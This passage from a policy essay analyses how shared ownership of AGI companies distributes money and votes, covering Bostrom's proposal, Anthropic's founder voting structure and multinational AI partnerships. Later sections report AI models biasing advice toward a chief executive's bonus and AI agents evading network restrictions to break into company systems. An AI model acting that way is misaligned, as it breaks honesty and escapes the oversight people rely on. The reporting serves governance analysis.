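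An investor is also safer if part of the business is in its own country. Nexperia's court-appointed officials say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, whatever the Dutch court decides. In 2026 a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and an equipment maker, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). These assets have given Wingtech bargaining power but have not restored its control of the Dutch headquarters. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the lost Chinese supply. An American AGI company could similarly adapt to losing a data centre in China.

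If two countries each own shares in the other's AI developer, either can respond to a seizure of its shares by seizing the other's. This threat protects both investors well during the race, but it protects the loser poorly once the other side has built AGI. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer are each worth $2 trillion and each country owns 20% of the other's company. Each has $400 billion at risk, so neither gains by starting a round of seizures. If the American company then builds AGI and is worth $20 trillion, while the Chinese company falls to $500 billion, the United States could seize shares worth $4 trillion and lose only $100 billion in return.

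Fearon describes a remedy that does not depend on the stronger side's goodwill. In earlier centuries, a European state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. For AGI, the equivalent would be sharing model weights and computing power, as in Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory. The rival would then keep enough power to harm the leader if it broke the agreement, but the leader would have to give up its lead.

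## Whether shared ownership spreads power or entrenches it

Selling shares in an AGI company lets more people benefit financially, but it spreads power only if the shares carry enough votes to change what the company does. Otherwise, a handful of people could still make the decisions about AGI, even if the host country honoured every share.

### Bostrom's comparison with a national project

Bostrom argues that selling shares in AGI Corp to the world would be fairer than building AGI in a project owned by the US government. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project would exclude the other 95.8%, who produce 74% of the world's output. Anyone with savings and a broker could buy shares, and governments, charities and religious organisations could buy them for people too poor to invest.

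He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. To calculate it, line people up from poorest to richest and plot the fraction of the total that the poorest 10% own, then the poorest 20%, and so on. If B is the area under this curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B. When a fraction f of the population divides everything equally and the rest have nothing, B is f/2, so the coefficient is

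1 − f.

For a project that all Americans own equally, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. He starts from the figure for all wealth (0.89) and raises it slightly because shares are more concentrated. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of wealth.

The national project's figure assumes that every American has an equal stake and an equal say, an assumption Bostrom calls optimistic. If stakes among Americans have a Gini coefficient of g, the world figure becomes 1 − f(1 − g). If g is 0.91, the same as for world share ownership, the world figure rises to 0.996. The Manhattan Project suggests that citizens' influence could also be very unequal. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman did not find out until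 after President Roosevelt died.

Bostrom's figure for OGI also makes the generous assumption that its shares would be spread like shares in general. Founders usually own much more of a young company than anyone owns of a typical listed one. At the offer price, Anthropic's seven founders held about an eighth of the company. But if the other shares were spread like shares in general, this would raise the coefficient only from 0.91 to 0.92, so Bostrom's conclusion about money holds up well.

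### Counting votes separately

Bostrom uses the same figures for financial gains and for influence, which works only if every share has the same vote. Suppose instead that a few people cast a fraction s of the votes, while the remaining votes are spread with a Gini coefficient of g. The coefficient for votes is then

1 − (1 − s)(1 − g).

The table uses 0.91, the middle of Bostrom's range, for g.

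| Arrangement | Gini coefficient for votes |
|---|---|
| Company with equal votes for every share | 0.91 |
| The same company, with three fund managers casting 25% of the votes | 0.93 |
| Founders have 50.1% of the votes, as at Anthropic | 0.96 |
| Founders have ten Class C shares out of 1,000, as in the AGI Corp example | 0.99 |
| National project in which all Americans have an equal say | 0.96 |
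| National project in which Americans' influence is as unequal as share ownership | More than 0.99 |

A company with Anthropic's voting rules distributes power about as unequally as a perfectly democratic American national project would. It looks better than a national project run by a few officials, which may be the more realistic comparison.

The Gini coefficient is also a poor measure of power, because it mostly reflects how many people have nothing. It is 0.96 both for an equal split of votes among 340 million Americans, where winning a vote would take 170 million people, and for the arrangement in which four of Anthropic's founders can decide how to cast 50.1% of the votes.

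### Control by founders and fund managers

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can control their special share. Four founders own about 7% of the company. The share prospectus warns buyers of ordinary shares that they cannot change the outcome of a stockholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Selling more shares would not change this, because the founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own and cannot be diluted, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

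The founders share control with an independent trust, which elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal reported. But the trust does not answer to the shareholders, and its power exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule that requires an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the founders, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has disappeared, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it slow for either hostile bidders or worried investors to replace the board.

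The safety argument for this arrangement is that founders who cannot lose a vote could pause development even if shareholders objected, but they could also refuse to pause if shareholders were frightened. Anthropic warns in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Seven people are at least harder to corrupt than one, and The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, whose public offering concentrated power with Elon Musk. A foreign government seeking influence would get very little from either company.

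Large fund managers have the opposite problem, since they have many votes but little of their own money at stake. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies, according to research that Bostrom cites. He compares fund managers to elected politicians, because savers choose who will vote for them. The comparison is rather weak. Politicians campaign on how they will vote, while most savers choose a fund for its fees and returns, or hold one because their employer picked it.

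AGI Corp's share classes could also entrench a group of countries, since only those that accept the framework for responsible AI could buy shares with extra votes. Ideally, governments would agree on the framework. If the United States wrote it alone, it would be choosing which foreign shareholders could hold extra votes in a company it already regulated.

### A protected company and its investors

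OGI-1, the version with one leading company, would concentrate power much more than OGI-N. Besides waiving antitrust law, the United States could ban unlicensed AGI development and license only AGI Corp. Bostrom adds that it could press other countries to ban competing projects. In the race models, fewer competitors usually meant less danger, which is some reason to favour a single company. But customers would have no other supplier, and engineers who objected to the company's plans would have nowhere else to do the same work. Bostrom also notes that competition could pass much of AGI's profit on to customers, while a monopoly would keep it for shareholders.

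Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will resist expropriation, but owning shares can give them the same financial reason to oppose safety rules. Suppose a politician has $10 million in AGI Corp. A special tax that cuts the company's value by 10% costs that politician $1 million, and so does a testing requirement that delays a product and lowers the share price by the same amount. Bostrom observes that American defence contractors have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. AGI companies could use these methods against regulation as well as seizure.

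*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds have interests beyond AI developers, because they also own most of the companies now using AI for lending, hiring and medical diagnosis. If an AI system failed across many of these companies at once, diversification would not protect the funds. The paper therefore calls on investors to join in asking every developer to say who can stop a dangerous system. The funds would have some leverage while developers still need new capital, but Anthropic's voting rules would not let them force it to answer.

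### Paying the people who ran the race

Buying shares from founders also means accepting their gains as legitimate. Wei Dai's objection to OGI was that some of these people had increased the risk of extinction. In Anthropic's public offering, each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares, according to Financial Express. At $83 a share, that came to about $280 million each, so nearly $2 billion of the buyers' money went to the founders instead of the company.

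According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom appealed to the presumption against confiscation and also replied that moral praise and condemnation are better suited to judging what people did under the existing rules. He was willing to tax very large fortunes, but his example of an extra 10% tax above $1 trillion would not affect Anthropic's founders for a long time. Each still owns shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and the value of those shares would have to rise fiftyfold to reach $1 trillion.

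Wide ownership could make it harder to take back the founders' gains later. The founders own about an eighth of Anthropic, so a special tax on the company's profits would take about $7 from other shareholders for every $1 it took from the founders. Those employees, pension savers and foreign funds would have good reason to object. A tax on individual fortunes would avoid this problem, provided the founders could not easily move abroad or shift their money there.

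The Straits Times reported that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so they may not keep most of the money. But giving away shares does not necessarily mean giving away votes. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei has irrevocable rights to vote 4,621,120 shares held by donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. The special founders' share would also have 50.1% of the votes however much the founders donated.

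### Whether shareholders could stop a seizure of power

A leader trying to seize power has usually needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate much of policing, intelligence analysis, propaganda and military work, which could make coups easier. Shareholders also depend on human cooperation, because they rarely see inside the company and need auditors, analysts and engineers to tell the board when something is wrong. If AI systems did this work, they might be more loyal to the chief executive than the people they replaced.

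In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested a mild form of this loyalty. They asked eight AI models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was on course to pass this target by $40,000 in some trials and to miss it by $30,000 in others, where a cut could secure the bonus. They also told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor, and instructed every model to be objective.

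| Who the model reported to | Increase in recommended cuts when the bonus was at risk |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 percentage points |
| Board | 3.5 percentage points |
| External auditor | 4.3 percentage points |

The bonus had no detectable effect on advice about an equipment purchase that could not change operating income. In a follow-up with four models that reported to the chief executive, recommended cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus belonged to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it belonged to another executive.

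This evidence is modest. The models were mostly small and old by the standards of late 2026, and three of the eight showed no significant bias towards the chief executive. The difference between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065), although it was significant when the auditor and the board were combined (p = 0.027). Tilting a budget recommendation is also much less serious than helping with a coup. Still, a couple of sentences about whom the models worked for seem to have been enough to bias them, without anyone asking for a favour. A chief executive who deliberately trained models for personal loyalty could presumably produce a stronger bias.

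Shareholders would also have little time to react. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Those engineers were insiders with full access, whereas shareholders typically get financial reports every quarter and vote once a year. The takeoff period in Gan's main example lasts only 18 months. A government that owned shares in a public benefit corporation could sue it for neglecting its public mission, as Bostrom suggests, but the takeoff might well be over before the case was decided.

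Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop its work. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but not the power to halt its work. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor who would have that power by contract, paid from a fund shared by all the laboratories so that no company could punish an unwelcome decision by withholding money. The supervisor could block a training run above a set size or keep AI agents from operating outside a secure test environment. Such a supervisor would do more for a shareholder worried about a reckless or power-hungry chief executive than a few percent of the votes would.

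Shareholders have even less power over a host government. Bostrom notes that the United States can use the Defense Production Act to make companies disclose their capabilities and prioritize government orders, without owning any shares. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic as proof that "even the most principled corporate document cannot constrain state power". The blacklisting did not cripple Anthropic, which raised a record sum from investors later that year. But the Pentagon did not need those investors' permission to punish the company, and a government with its own AGI would depend on investors even less.

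Bostrom's main protection against a power grab, the dual veto, fails if the company and the government collude. A president and a chief executive who agreed to use AGI against their opponents would hold both vetoes. Placing officials inside the company, which Bostrom suggests if progress is very fast, would improve oversight but make such an agreement easier to reach and hide.

### What excluded countries might build

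Countries that get neither votes nor reliable access may decide to build AGI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers" do this in partnership. These are countries that have considerable talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The paper does not name the members, although most of its examples are European. Its authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several researchers from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative.

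They argue that these countries must otherwise choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can cut off service, copy sensitive data or hold back its best systems. If they avoid foreign models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Dividends from shares in AGI Corp might make a country richer, but they would solve neither problem. Its hospitals and ministries would still depend on a model that the US government could switch off.

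The partnership would have a few main research sites and would use computing power in several countries. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and would receive licences to use the models, possibly in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers would make most decisions so that the project could move quickly. Abecassis and colleagues leave the details of voting to the founding members.

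Their cost projections start from the most expensive systems of 2025 and extend past growth.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

A group of rich countries could afford this, and the European Union has already committed more than €20 billion to AI computing. But the cost figures are for one training run and one cluster, and a laboratory may need several of each in a year. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments is more than 40 times the projected price of the leading cluster in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues cite another forecast that such a cluster will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by then, and they accept that members would probably have to invest much more to keep up.

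The partnership would also start from a poor position. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Five planned European sites, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips, would help, although other users would want those chips too. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership could recruit enough talent because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who emigrated to America years ago, and it does not show that they would go home.

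The partnership might therefore fall well short of the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues reply that clever research can make up for some missing hardware, as it did for DeepSeek, and that even a partial success would leave members with better infrastructure and more bargaining power. This seems plausible, but a model several months behind would still leave members partly dependent. Members would also need American chips, so the United States could stop the project by refusing to sell them.

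If the partnership reached the frontier, it would spread power by adding a competitor, but in Gan's model, catastrophe was much more likely with three laboratories than with two. Abecassis and colleagues expect a better effect, because a responsible project could attract scarce researchers and push other developers to behave more responsibly to keep theirs. Both effects could occur, and nobody has good evidence on which would be larger.

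A broader offer of shared ownership might prevent the new project. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would make Germany, Japan, Canada and Britain founders, which would leave the new project with fewer likely members. France and India would not be founders, and they would have some of the strongest reasons to start a project. France already has its own AI company, Mistral, and a large public computing programme. But the founders' control of the chip supply might keep either country from finishing a project.

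### The cases compared

For proposals, the last column of the table gives the likely effect instead of an observed one.

| Arrangement | Who gets money | Who gets votes | Who is shut out | Independent projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Members, in proportion to use | Members, roughly in proportion to use | Private competitors, for a time | Few for a decade, then many |
| Urenco | British and Dutch governments, two German utilities | Three governments, each with a veto | Other countries | Three programmes slowly became one, but stolen designs spread |
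| Eurodif | Member countries' investors | Mainly France | Iran, after 1979 | Allies built none, Iran built its own |
| OGI | Anyone who buys shares | Mostly founders, then approved countries | People without savings | Rivals' projects probably continue |
| Intelsat for AGI | Investors, plus all countries in good standing | Mainly the United States and eight allies | China, from any veto | Members stop, China may not |
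| Joint US-China laboratory | Both governments equally | Both governments equally | Everyone else | Two main rivals share one, if neither cheats |
| Gulf investments | State funds | Few or none for the funds | Most Chinese investors | Continued |
| American public stake | Americans | Depends on the plan | Foreign citizens | Foreign projects continue |
| Google's stake in Anthropic | Google | None for Google | Not applicable | Google's continued |
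| Bridge-power partnership | Members, by agreement | Members, terms undecided | The United States and China | One more, if it succeeds |

Intelsat is the clearest case of power spreading after the founding countries had signed, because the American share shrank as other countries used the satellites more. Neither Anthropic's structure nor MacAskill's plan has a comparable mechanism, so Anthropic's founders would keep their majority, and the United States would keep its majority under MacAskill's plan, however much others invested.
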